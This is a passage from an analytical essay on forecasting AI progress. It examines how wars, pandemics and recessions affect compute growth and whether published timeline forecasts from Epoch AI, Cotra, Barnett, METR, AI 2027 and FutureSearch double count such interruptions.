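Using a longer window helps less than one might expect, since 50 years would still contain no once-in-a-century shock 61% of the time (first table). A longer window should also make the estimated growth rate more accurate, though, and Farmer and Lafond calculated by how much.

Their formula assumes a random walk with drift, in which the effect of each shock lasts. Let $m$ be the number of yearly changes in the window and $\tau$ the number of years ahead that one is forecasting. If errors are measured in multiples of the typical year-to-year fluctuation, as estimated from the window, then

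$$\text{expected squared error} = (\tau + \tau^2/m) \times \frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

The first term in the brackets, $\tau$, comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year however well the forecaster knows the past. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes and less the more data it uses. The final fraction corrects for estimating the size of the fluctuations from the same few years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar formula for forecasts based on the total number of units produced. When production grows steadily, the variance of the errors is exactly the same under both formulas, so adding production figures doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

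For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives:

| Window | Future shocks ($\tau$) | Growth-rate error ($\tau^2/m$) | Final fraction | Typical error (square root of the total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 10 | 6.7 | 1.17 | 4.4 |
| 50 years | 10 | 2.0 | 1.04 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 |

More than tripling the window reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, and no amount of past data could reduce it by much more than a quarter. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from future shocks.

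The formula also assumes that the underlying growth rate stays the same. This seems roughly true for technology costs. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years and found that errors shrank with longer windows about as much as they should if the rates were constant. The assumption is plainly false for training compute, which doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and has grown about 4.4-fold a year since. A 50-year window ending in 2025 would contain 34 slow years and 16 fast ones, so growth would average only about 2.1-fold a year. After ten years, a forecast based on the recent rate would be about 1,400 times as high as one based on that average.

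Compute grew slowly before 2010 mainly because research groups relied on cheaper hardware and didn't greatly increase their budgets. A 50-year window therefore lowers the forecast for a reason unrelated to wars or depressions, and nobody has connected the size of the reduction to how often they occur. It makes more sense to estimate the growth rate from the period when the present trend has held, and the frequency of large shocks from centuries of wars, epidemics and economic crises.

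### Epoch AI's return to the older trend

In 2022 Epoch AI published a projection of training compute that draws on the whole record since 1952 without averaging it into one rate. Compute starts out doubling every six months, as it had since 2010, and gradually returns to roughly the pace of earlier decades. The growth rate in year $t$ is a blend of the fast and slow rates:

$$g^* = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w(t)} \times g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w(t)}, \qquad w(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2(R-2022)^2}\right)$$

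$R$ is the reversion date, when growth has slowed substantially toward the older pace. The weight $w$ on the fast rate is 1 in 2022, about 0.6 at $R$, and 0.14 when twice as much time has passed since 2022.

Epoch AI set the reversion date by estimating how long developers could afford the fast trend. When compute grows much faster than hardware gets cheaper, budgets have to keep growing, and spending can't grow much faster than the economy for many years. Cheaper computing and more specialized chips let developers sustain the trend for longer.

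| Scenario | Years for computing costs to fall tenfold | How much longer the fast trend can last (from 2022) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | About 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 | About 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 | About 18 years | 5% |

Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 paths. In the median projection, compute grows about 3.6-fold a year between 2025 and 2030, 2.4-fold in the 2030s and 1.9-fold in the 2040s. In August 2046 it reaches about $2 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, the median of six benchmarks from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it might take to train a transformative AI system. If compute instead kept doubling every six months from the projected level for 2025, it would reach that benchmark around 2039, about seven years earlier.

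This calculation does not model wars, pandemics or depressions. The reversion date depends on the cost of computing and the limits of budgets, and every simulated path slows down eventually. A large shock, by contrast, could strike in any year or might never come, and growth might resume afterwards at the fast rate. A forecaster who starts from this projection can therefore make a separate allowance for a great-power war without double counting, but she would be double counting if she also subtracted for AI companies running out of money.

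The slowdown hadn't arrived by 2025. The median projection for the largest model that year was about $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a range up to $1.4 \times 10^{26}$. Grok 4, which held the record in September 2025, used roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$, about six times the median. This doesn't refute a spending limit, since even the bearish scenario allowed the fast trend to last until about 2030. Epoch AI also said that the exercise showed what past trends would imply and was not its best prediction. It even thought that the older pace might be too fast for later decades, because computer hardware could improve more slowly.

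### Pooling many technologies

One can also look for rare shocks by studying more technologies instead of going further back in time. The 53 cost series that Farmer and Lafond used contain about a thousand yearly observations in total. If these observations were independent, a once-in-a-century shock should appear about ten times.

The 53 series are far from independent, because a world war would hit every technology in the same years. They also cover a narrow stretch of history. About three-quarters of them concern chemicals, and those data mostly stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Only one series, US milk prices, runs for more than 40 years. Pooling therefore adds a lot of evidence about setbacks in single industries, but very little about shocks that hit all industries together. Barro's 35 countries have the same weakness, since so many of their disasters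 came in the same few episodes.

This makes a finding by Farmer and Lafond less reassuring than it would otherwise be. They found little evidence in the forecast errors of heavy tails, meaning extreme changes that come more often than a bell curve would predict. In their simulations, heavy-tailed shocks mainly enlarged the errors in short-term forecasts and made little difference to long-term ones.

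Wars and epidemics, by contrast, have extremely heavy tails. In the distributions that Clauset fitted to wars and Marani and colleagues fitted to epidemics, the largest events dominate so much that the average size never stabilizes, however long the record. Perhaps most of that violence and disease doesn't affect production costs, or perhaps the cost data don't contain a shock large enough to matter. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It may also be too weak to detect moderately heavy tails, because Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's volatility from only five yearly changes, and that alone makes extreme errors more common.

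The choice of technologies raises the survivorship problem again. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. This suited their purpose of studying technologies that improve, but a forecaster at the start of the series would not have known which ones to drop.

Nuclear power is the most informative of the 13, because someone who had pooled promising technologies in 1960 would surely have included it. Its cost rose by about 13% a year on their logarithmic measure, partly because of the expense of making it safer. American forecasters didn't anticipate this, and for several decades they underestimated its cost by a factor of about three. Several others on the list matter less, since few people would have expected crude oil, corn or cane sugar to get steadily cheaper the way transistors did.

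Farmer and Lafond checked that their results barely change when they remove half of the technologies at random. That is a good test of whether a few unusual series drive the findings, but it can't correct for the absence of failed technologies from the sample. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges therefore describe technologies that kept improving. A forecaster who applies them to AI assumes that AI will keep improving too, which a large enough shock could prevent.

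## Would a shock of the same size do more damage to AI now?

Training compute kept growing through COVID-19 and the chip shortage, but that is reassuring only if AI is no more exposed to such events now than it was then. Exposure depends on how much computing power a shock takes from AI developers and how much that loss slows the improvement of their models.

### The cost of a leading model

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards made for video games to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that led much of the field to take up deep learning. Each card sold for about $500, and training took less than a week. A recession could hardly have made this unaffordable. The researchers also didn't need anyone to build chips for AI, since gamers had already paid for the cards' development.

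GPT-3 cost a few million dollars to train in 2020. If training costs grew at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a comparable run in 2025 would have cost more than $1 billion. That figure may be too high, because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, but even a tenth of it would be far beyond most universities' budgets.

Developers also need data centres for their experiments and their customers, and four companies do much of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how much they expect to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026:

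| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. That is about $1.6 million a minute, so every few minutes they spent as much as GPT-3 cost to train. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because the companies' spending pays for much more than training.

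The total for 2026 is slightly uncertain because sources disagree about which year Microsoft's $170 billion covers. 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, applies it to 2027 and says Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion that year.

### Borrowed money

The fall in private investment in 2022 and 2023 didn't visibly slow the largest training runs, partly because companies such as Google paid for them out of their own revenue. That protection is weaker now. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the last twelve months, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investment site. Meta's capital spending exceeded its cash from operations for the first time in the third quarter. Bank of America estimates that in 2027 the biggest data-centre builders could spend up to $1.16 trillion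 and have about $163 billion less cash than they need, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

They are borrowing to cover the gap. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published late that year, the Bank of England expected outside investors to finance about half of AI infrastructure spending, mostly through debt. A year later, the Bank estimated that the large technology companies would more than double their AI-related bond sales, to over $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank put the companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, and warned that these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

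Financial trouble can also spread from weak companies to strong ones. Microsoft rents some of its computing from smaller firms, such as CoreWeave, that have borrowed heavily to buy AI chips. On November 25, 2026, the yield on some CoreWeave bonds rose to almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). A firm borrowing at close to that rate would struggle to profit from chips that may be outdated within a few years. If such firms stopped buying chips, Microsoft would have to find the computing elsewhere or do without it. The Bank of England also noted that some private lenders had become choosier about AI projects, and that stress at one firm can make it harder for similar projects to raise money, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

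A fall in AI share prices is already testing how much spending depends on investors' confidence. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% of their value between October 6 and November 20. The four companies' spending forecasts hardly changed in October, but much of the fall came afterwards, so their forecasts for 2027 will be better evidence.

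### Shortages of memory and power

Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. SK Hynix expects the shortage of memory chips to last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, its newest generation of this memory, and that demand for high-bandwidth memory is about twice the supply. New factories take years to build. A $13 billion factory planned by SK Hynix won't start production until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

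Electricity is also scarce. The insurance broker Howden estimates that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2% (Arshad 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). The International Energy Agency expects data-centre capacity worldwide to double from about 120 gigawatts to 240 by the end of the decade (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The agency warns that transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power plants. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*, which also lists shortages of workers and gas turbines, slow permits and local opposition as obstacles.

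These shortages make AI more vulnerable to some shocks and less vulnerable to others. If a war or an earthquake closed a major memory factory, the remaining factories would have little spare capacity to make up the lost output. AI developers could outbid phone and computer makers for some of the remaining supply, as they already do, but they now need so much memory that this would not fully cover the loss. A shortage would have been less of a problem in 2012 for AlexNet's creators, who needed only two graphics cards and could have bought them secondhand.

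A recession, by contrast, would reduce demand, and unfilled orders would absorb part of the drop. If customers really want twice as much high-bandwidth memory as manufacturers can make, orders could fall by almost half before AI developers received any less.

The queue may be much shorter than it looks, though, because customers who fear a shortage ask for more than they need. American data-centre developers have requested 1,066 gigawatts of grid connections, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of that, according to TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'*. Many developers file the same project with several utilities. When Exelon, an American utility, began requiring financial commitments, the data-centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 gigawatts to about 11.

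### From less compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much a loss of computing power would slow AI. Its model starts from two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ measures the quality of the algorithms, so that doubling $A$ helps as much as doubling $C$. $F$ converts the product of $A$ and $C$ into a time horizon. In the second equation, $E$ is the compute researchers use to run experiments that improve algorithms. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

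If $E$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. The model also assumes that developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so both grow at the same rate. Writing $g$ for growth rates on a logarithmic scale, this gives

$$g_Y = \epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The 1 in the brackets is the benefit of larger training runs, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the benefit of the better algorithms that researchers find with more experiments. Losing compute therefore slows progress twice over.

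If $\epsilon$ is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The paper infers that $\epsilon$ is constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. As a check, it compares smaller and larger versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms barely differ between sizes. A single value of $\epsilon$ explains 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers used the compute. But the benefit of extra compute seems to level off somewhat in the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

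The paper then applies the formula to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability about seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because models start further from that goal, so more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. For example, if growth halves three years from now, a milestone that was four years away arrives one year late, and one that was six years away arrives three years late. If the benefit of extra compute does level off, the delays are longer still.

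The seven-year delay comes from OpenAI's projection that budget growth will eventually slow and never return to its earlier pace. The projection includes no shock, so the delay is not an estimate of a recession's effect. In this model, stopping compute growth for one year would delay every later milestone by roughly a year, or less if developers caught up afterwards.

The formula also helps show how much more a budget freeze would slow AI now than before 2010, when research groups could keep up with the compute trend on a flat budget. In the two scenarios to which Epoch AI gave the most weight in its 2022 projection, computing costs fall tenfold every 7 or 12 years. At those rates, if developers froze their budgets for training and experiments, their compute would grow only about 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is between an eighth and just over a fifth of the recent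 4.4-fold annual growth. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, the doubling time of 196 days that METR measured since 2019 would lengthen to between two and a half and four years.

This result depends on the assumption that compute for experiments, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference: halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that could do the research would make a much bigger difference, because they might keep improving their own software without more chips. The model assumes this feedback loop doesn't happen, so its forecasts apply only until one begins.

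### Reasons to expect less damage

Companies now earn far more from AI than they did in 2020, which gives them a reason to keep their data centres running through a recession. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 103% from a year earlier at Google's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 39% at Amazon's, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*. Amazon's cloud business also has $578 billion in unfilled orders.

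Fast growth can end abruptly, however. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, points out that internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but that growth slowed about tenfold after the dot-com boom. Revenue may also protect AI companies better than it protects their progress toward AGI. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an essay on how investors could shape AI progress, argues that a falling stock market would push AI companies towards products that make money soon, such as customer-service agents, and away from building an AI researcher.

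One reader of the essay replied that if private funding ran out, the United States and China would both use public money to keep going, because neither would want to lose the race. The reader expected Google and xAI to survive on their own money first, and Microsoft and Amazon to support OpenAI and Anthropic. This is plausible, although Amazon's negative cash flow makes its support less dependable than it seemed then. Political opposition can also hold AI back. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the American midterm elections in November, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity faced new risk. A government that feared losing a war might well override such opposition, but money alone couldn't quickly replace a destroyed chip factory.

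Chip supply should grow. SK Hynix plans to spend at least $30 billion on new capacity in 2026, and Amazon designs its own AI chips, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia. Wang (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that investors worry the expansion could end in oversupply. Oversupply would hurt chipmakers but lower prices for AI developers, perhaps just when their budgets were tight. A slump that came before the new factories were finished could raise prices instead, because manufacturers would have less reason to complete them.

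Developers would also keep the chips they already own. After a financial shock, they could move some of them from serving customers to research and keep looking for better algorithms. The compute-slowdown model allows for this, but the gains come more and more slowly. Its equations imply that algorithms have recently improved about 3.5-fold a year, though this estimate is very uncertain. If compute for experiments stopped growing and $\beta$ were 1, so that the same experiments added the same amount to $A$ each year, the next 3.5-fold improvement would take two years and the one after that seven.

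Erdil is more pessimistic about progress on a fixed stock of chips. He argues that most important software innovations take a lot of compute to discover and work only in large models, so algorithmic progress might slow sharply if compute stopped growing. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI compute no more than doubled. If he is wrong and AI systems become able to improve their own software on existing chips, a shock that stopped chip production would do much less harm once they could than before.

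## Which published AI forecasts include interruptions, and how?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give each kind of derailment its own factor, so readers can see how much each one lowers the forecast. Most forecasters publish a date or a range without saying whether it allows for a war or a recession. Before adjusting such a forecast for war, pandemic or recession, a reader needs to know where its growth rates come from and whether the forecaster has already adjusted for these events.

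### Cotra and Barnett

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) combines several estimates rather than extending a single trend. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain-like system and predicted when developers would have that much. She counted better algorithms as extra compute, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a result is equivalent to twice the hardware. Her median forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

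A war wouldn't change how much compute a brain-like system needs, but it could delay the date when developers have it. A discount for interruptions could therefore count them twice only if Cotra's growth rates already include them, which would require that she took those rates from past data. The summary of her method in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* doesn't mention wars or recessions, so it doesn't show whether her rates include them. This probably matters little for recessions, because the price of computing has fallen through every one since 1945 without a visible slowdown. Even a rate fitted to that record would include almost no recession effect to count twice.

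Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, told a reader that his 2023 model was aggressive in ignoring exogenous delays, meaning delays from outside AI. The model combines the compute needed for transformative AI with the growth of spending, the falling price of computing and the improvement of algorithms. Barnett assumed that these trends would continue at roughly their historical rates. For algorithms, he cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, had halved about every nine months. Historical rates like this already include any effect of ordinary setbacks during the deep-learning era, but the model has no term for worse ones.

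Barnett then gave two forecasts. Assuming no substantial delays or large disasters such as war, he thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years, or by 2038. After allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong, he put his median about 20 years away, and the curve he published had a median of 2045. In a footnote, he listed the events that the first forecast excluded, including great-power wars and a global depression. Neither had happened in the deep-learning era, so the data don't already reflect them and his allowance for them doesn't count them twice. But a reader who started from 2045 and adjusted again for war would be repeating his adjustment.

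One of Barnett's readers also pointed out a limit on how far possible delays can lower a forecast. A model by Tom Davidson, run with aggressive settings, gave a 28% chance of transformative AI by 2030, while Barnett's original curve gave 2%. Barnett said his biggest disagreement was that Davidson's model assumed no regulation, coordinated delay or war. The reader replied that there was surely at least a 20% chance of no significant delay, and 20% of 28% is almost 6%. Barnett accepted that he should probably have said 3–6%. He later raised the figure to 18%, though he attributed most of the change to the awkward tool he had used to draw the curve. The reader's argument applies to any forecast that is lowered to allow for disruptions, since the result should be at least the forecast without disruptions multiplied by the chance that none occur.

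### METR's fitted line

METR's time-horizon forecast is the clearest example of a fitted trend. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to 2019–2025 data and made no later adjustment to the date on which it reaches one-month tasks. The slope already includes any effect that COVID-19 and the chip shortage had on AI models' time horizons.

The 80% range for the one-month date is about two years wide. It comes from rerunning the calculation thousands of times with small random changes: resampling the tasks, test runs and AI models, varying the statistical settings, and adding noise to the human completion times. Resampling the models can give 2020 more weight and 2024 less, but it can't produce a year worse than any in the record. A two-year interruption would delay the date by the full width of the range.

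A separate trend that Kwa and colleagues fitted to models from 2023 to 2025 gives a rough check on how much the setbacks of 2020–2022 slowed the full trend. It leaves out the shortest tasks and shows growth about 20% faster than over the whole period. Getting from o3 to one-month tasks requires six and a half doublings, which take 3.7 years at the slower rate and 3.1 at the faster one. Even if the pandemic and the chip shortage caused the entire difference, the full trend would allow only about seven months for such events. The true figure is probably much smaller, because the faster growth has other likely causes, such as training models to act as agents.

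A forecaster who adjusts METR's date to account for another pandemic like COVID-19 could be double counting by a few months at most, while adjusting it for a great-power war involves no double counting.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. According to the caption of its main chart, the forecast assumes no pandemic, nuclear war or other large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no serious supply chain disruption.

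They used two models. One extends METR's time horizons until they reach the level a superhuman coder would need. The other estimates when AI will max out RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the months needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Each forecaster also gave an overall judgement that takes account of other influences, "such as geopolitics and macroeconomics". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed its own estimates. These were the medians in April 2025:

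| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmark-and-gaps model | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | no estimate | 2032 | 2033 |

Of the forecasts here, the overall judgements come closest to subtracting for something the data already include. Lifland and Jurkovic started with an estimate that time horizons double every 4.5 months. They based it on METR's figure of seven months since 2019 and two faster ones, 3.5 months since 2024 and 2.5 months on a different coding benchmark since late 2023. Their chart assumes no pandemic, but the seven-month figure covers a period that included one. If COVID-19 slowed that trend, a later adjustment for the economy would count some of the same slowdown twice.

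The overlap would be tiny, though. Suppose the pandemic delayed the trend by six months, which is a high estimate given how little trace it left elsewhere. Without that delay, the seven-month doubling time would have been about 6.4 months. If the three figures had roughly equal weight, the 4.5-month doubling time would fall to about 4.4. Jurkovic's threshold was about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16, so the correction would bring their dates forward by one or two months. By comparison, Jurkovic's overall judgement was a year later than his models' dates, and Lifland's was two to three years later.

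It is unclear how much of those delays was for wars or recessions. Lifland later explained in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he had lengthened his forecast because of unknown unknowns, and that he was glad he had. In May 2025 he revised the models in response to feedback, which moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. The forecasters later found a coding error that had made the date about nine months too early. He seems to have chosen 2030 mostly to guard against mistakes like these, so the date may include only a small allowance for war.

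### FutureSearch's later dates

FutureSearch's forecasters expected superhuman coders much later than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but mostly for technical reasons. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* lists four gaps that the forecasters thought would take longer to close: complex codebases (8 months longer), working without outside feedback (14), cost and speed (7) and unforeseen difficulties (10). These add up to 39 months at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

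FutureSearch accounted for interruptions after running its model. The model alone gave a date of January 2032, and FutureSearch's overall judgement was November 2033. Schwarz describes the difference as about a year, but the dates are 22 months apart. He gives three main reasons for the later date. Governments might intervene or a geopolitical crisis might break out, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Leading companies might stumble, as OpenAI would if it lost a lawsuit over its corporate structure. The companies also might not make superhuman coders their main priority.

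METR's trend doesn't already account for an invasion of Taiwan, because nothing like it has happened since the series began. The same is true of most government action. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) thought government intervention might turn out to be the most important consideration, and pointed to the large American tariffs that President Trump announced the day before *AI 2027* came out.

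OpenAI was already putting much of its effort into consumer products in 2024, so the 2024 pace of progress, which FutureSearch used as its unit, already includes any slowdown this caused. Subtracting for it again is double counting unless AI companies shift even more effort away from AI research. This is the same mistake as counting a recession twice, although a focus on products is not an interruption.

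A year later, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the forecast from 2032 to 2031. Some of the expected friction had occurred by then. In February 2026 the US defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. A federal judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch still considered such friction real but had begun to doubt that it would slow development much. This is a sensible way to revise a derailment discount, since the events were about as likely as expected but seemed to do less damage. However, one clash over government contracts is weak evidence about the effects of an invasion of Taiwan. It is also unclear whether the new date includes any allowance for such events, because the 2032 date it replaces matches FutureSearch's earlier date from the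 model alone.

### The AI Futures Project's updates

A new model replaced the ones behind *AI 2027* in December 2025. It also starts from METR's time horizons, but growth in compute and research staff slows as companies run into limits on chips, investment, recruitment and energy. The new model's forecast is five years later than the old one's, and lower projections for these inputs account for about one year of that delay. A forecaster who took a date from this model and moved it later to allow for a shortage of investment would partly count the slowdown twice, as she would with Epoch AI's projection of a gradual return to older growth rates.

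The forecasters also made personal adjustments. Lifland added a year and a half for model error and data limits. Daniel Kokotajlo, the Project's director, moved every milestone back one year, partly from general caution, and widened his range in both directions. Neither gave wars or recessions as a main reason. The Project also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. This rule covers trends ending for any reason, so someone who used it to shorten a forecast would already have made some allowance for war.

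By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. FutureSearch says one reason was that they now put the doubling time for time horizons at four months instead of 5.5. The faster rate is based on more recent data, so it reflects fewer of the setbacks since 2019.

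Later in 2026 the Project admitted it had never been clear about what its dates assumed. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. In practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. They decided to make all later forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it down. They thought such forecasts would be more informative than ones that guessed how likely various slowdowns were.

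This makes the newer dates much easier to use, because readers can clearly discount them for government action or a safety pause without counting those risks twice. War and recession aren't in the Project's example, but they aren't technical limits either, so the condition presumably excludes them too.

The data behind the newer dates also leave little room for double counting. The Project's preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified calculation, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the level for an automated coder at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. He based the five months partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff taken seven months apart, which by themselves suggested a doubling time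 of only two months. No recession fell between the surveys, so a discount for recessions would not duplicate one already reflected in the survey data. However, seven months of answers from employees, who may overrate their own tools, are a weak basis for any growth rate.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also considered double counting. He wondered whether AI systems' unsound reasoning, or their failure to do what people want, might hold back automated coding. He pointed out that the uplift trend should already include these problems, since they had reduced uplift so far. But he added that the trend could still slow if they prove harder to fix than other problems, because they would then become the main obstacle, and only that slowdown would justify a further reduction.

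### The forecasts compared

In the table, mild setbacks are events like COVID-19 and the chip shortage, and large shocks are events like a great-power war or a depression.

| Forecast | Baseline and window | Later adjustment | Mild setbacks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Compute needed and when developers will have it; window unclear | Unclear | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Barnett's model, 2023 | Past growth rates, mostly from the deep-learning era | None | Included through the data | Left out |
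| Barnett's overall view, 2023 | Same | Five years or more, for regulation, other delays and model error | Included through the data, possibly subtracted again | Left out of the data, subtracted once |
| METR, 2025 | Fitted trend, 2019–2025 | None | Included through the data | Left out |
| *AI 2027* models, 2025 | Time horizons since 2019, weighted towards 2024 onwards | None | Partly included through the data | Left out |
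| *AI 2027* overall judgements, 2025 | Same | One to three years, for model error, geopolitics and the economy | Partly included, possibly subtracted again (one or two months) | Left out of the data, subtracted once |
| FutureSearch's overall judgement, 2025 | Estimated gaps at the 2024 pace | 22 months, for governments, geopolitics and company problems | Mostly left out | Left out of the data, subtracted once |
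| AI Futures Project, December 2025 to April 2026 | Time horizons, with slower growth of inputs | One to one and a half years in December, for model error, data and caution | Partly included through the data | Unsettled |
| AI Futures Project, later in 2026 | Mainly coding uplift, over months | For model error, not interruptions | Mostly left out | Left out |

None of these forecasters clearly adjusts for a large shock that the data already include. The possible overlaps involve mild setbacks, and the one in *AI 2027* amounts to only a month or two. A reader is more likely to go wrong by comparing dates that rest on different assumptions. For example, Lifland's overall judgement at the end of 2025 was mid-2032, well over a year earlier than FutureSearch's overall judgement of November 2033. Comparing Lifland's date with FutureSearch's 2032, which came from the model alone, would make the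 two forecasts appear to agree.

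## How large a discount remains once the overlap is removed?

Most of the forecasts compared above leave out great-power wars, severe pandemics and depressions. Readers who want to allow for these events need a residual discount, which is the part of a derailment discount that the fitted trend doesn't already include. They can estimate it from how often such events happen, how long each would delay AI, and how far ahead the forecast extends.

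Property insurers face a similar problem when they set premiums. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2000) warns American actuaries that a premium based on the last few years of claims may be too high if those years include a major hurricane, and too low if they don't. Insurers used to average catastrophe losses over 20 to 30 years. Then Hurricane Hugo in 1989, Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and several other disasters caused larger losses than insurers had thought possible, and some became insolvent. The Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026) describes a newer method. The actuary caps extreme losses in the past data, uses the capped data for the basic part of the premium, and adds a separate charge from a catastrophe model for losses above the cap.

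A forecaster can do much the same by letting the trend cover ordinary setbacks and adding an allowance for rare ones. Suppose her trend, fitted to data from 2010 to 2025, gives a 50% chance that AI will reach some threshold within ten years. The 50% and the lengths of the halts below are invented, so the results illustrate the method and don't predict when AI will arrive.

### Sorting the interruptions

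She starts by comparing how often each kind of event happened in her window with how often it happens in the long run.

| Interruption | Long-run frequency | Number in 2010–2025 | Compared with the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage, slump in AI investment | Unknown | One of each | Assumed typical |
| US recession | About one in 7 years | One | Too few |
| Pandemic like COVID-19 | One in 59 years | One | Too many |
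| War as deadly as the Second World War | 0.6% a year | None | Missing |
| Epidemic as intense as 1918 | 0.25% a year | None | Missing |
| Depression that slows technology | 0.5% a year | None | Missing |

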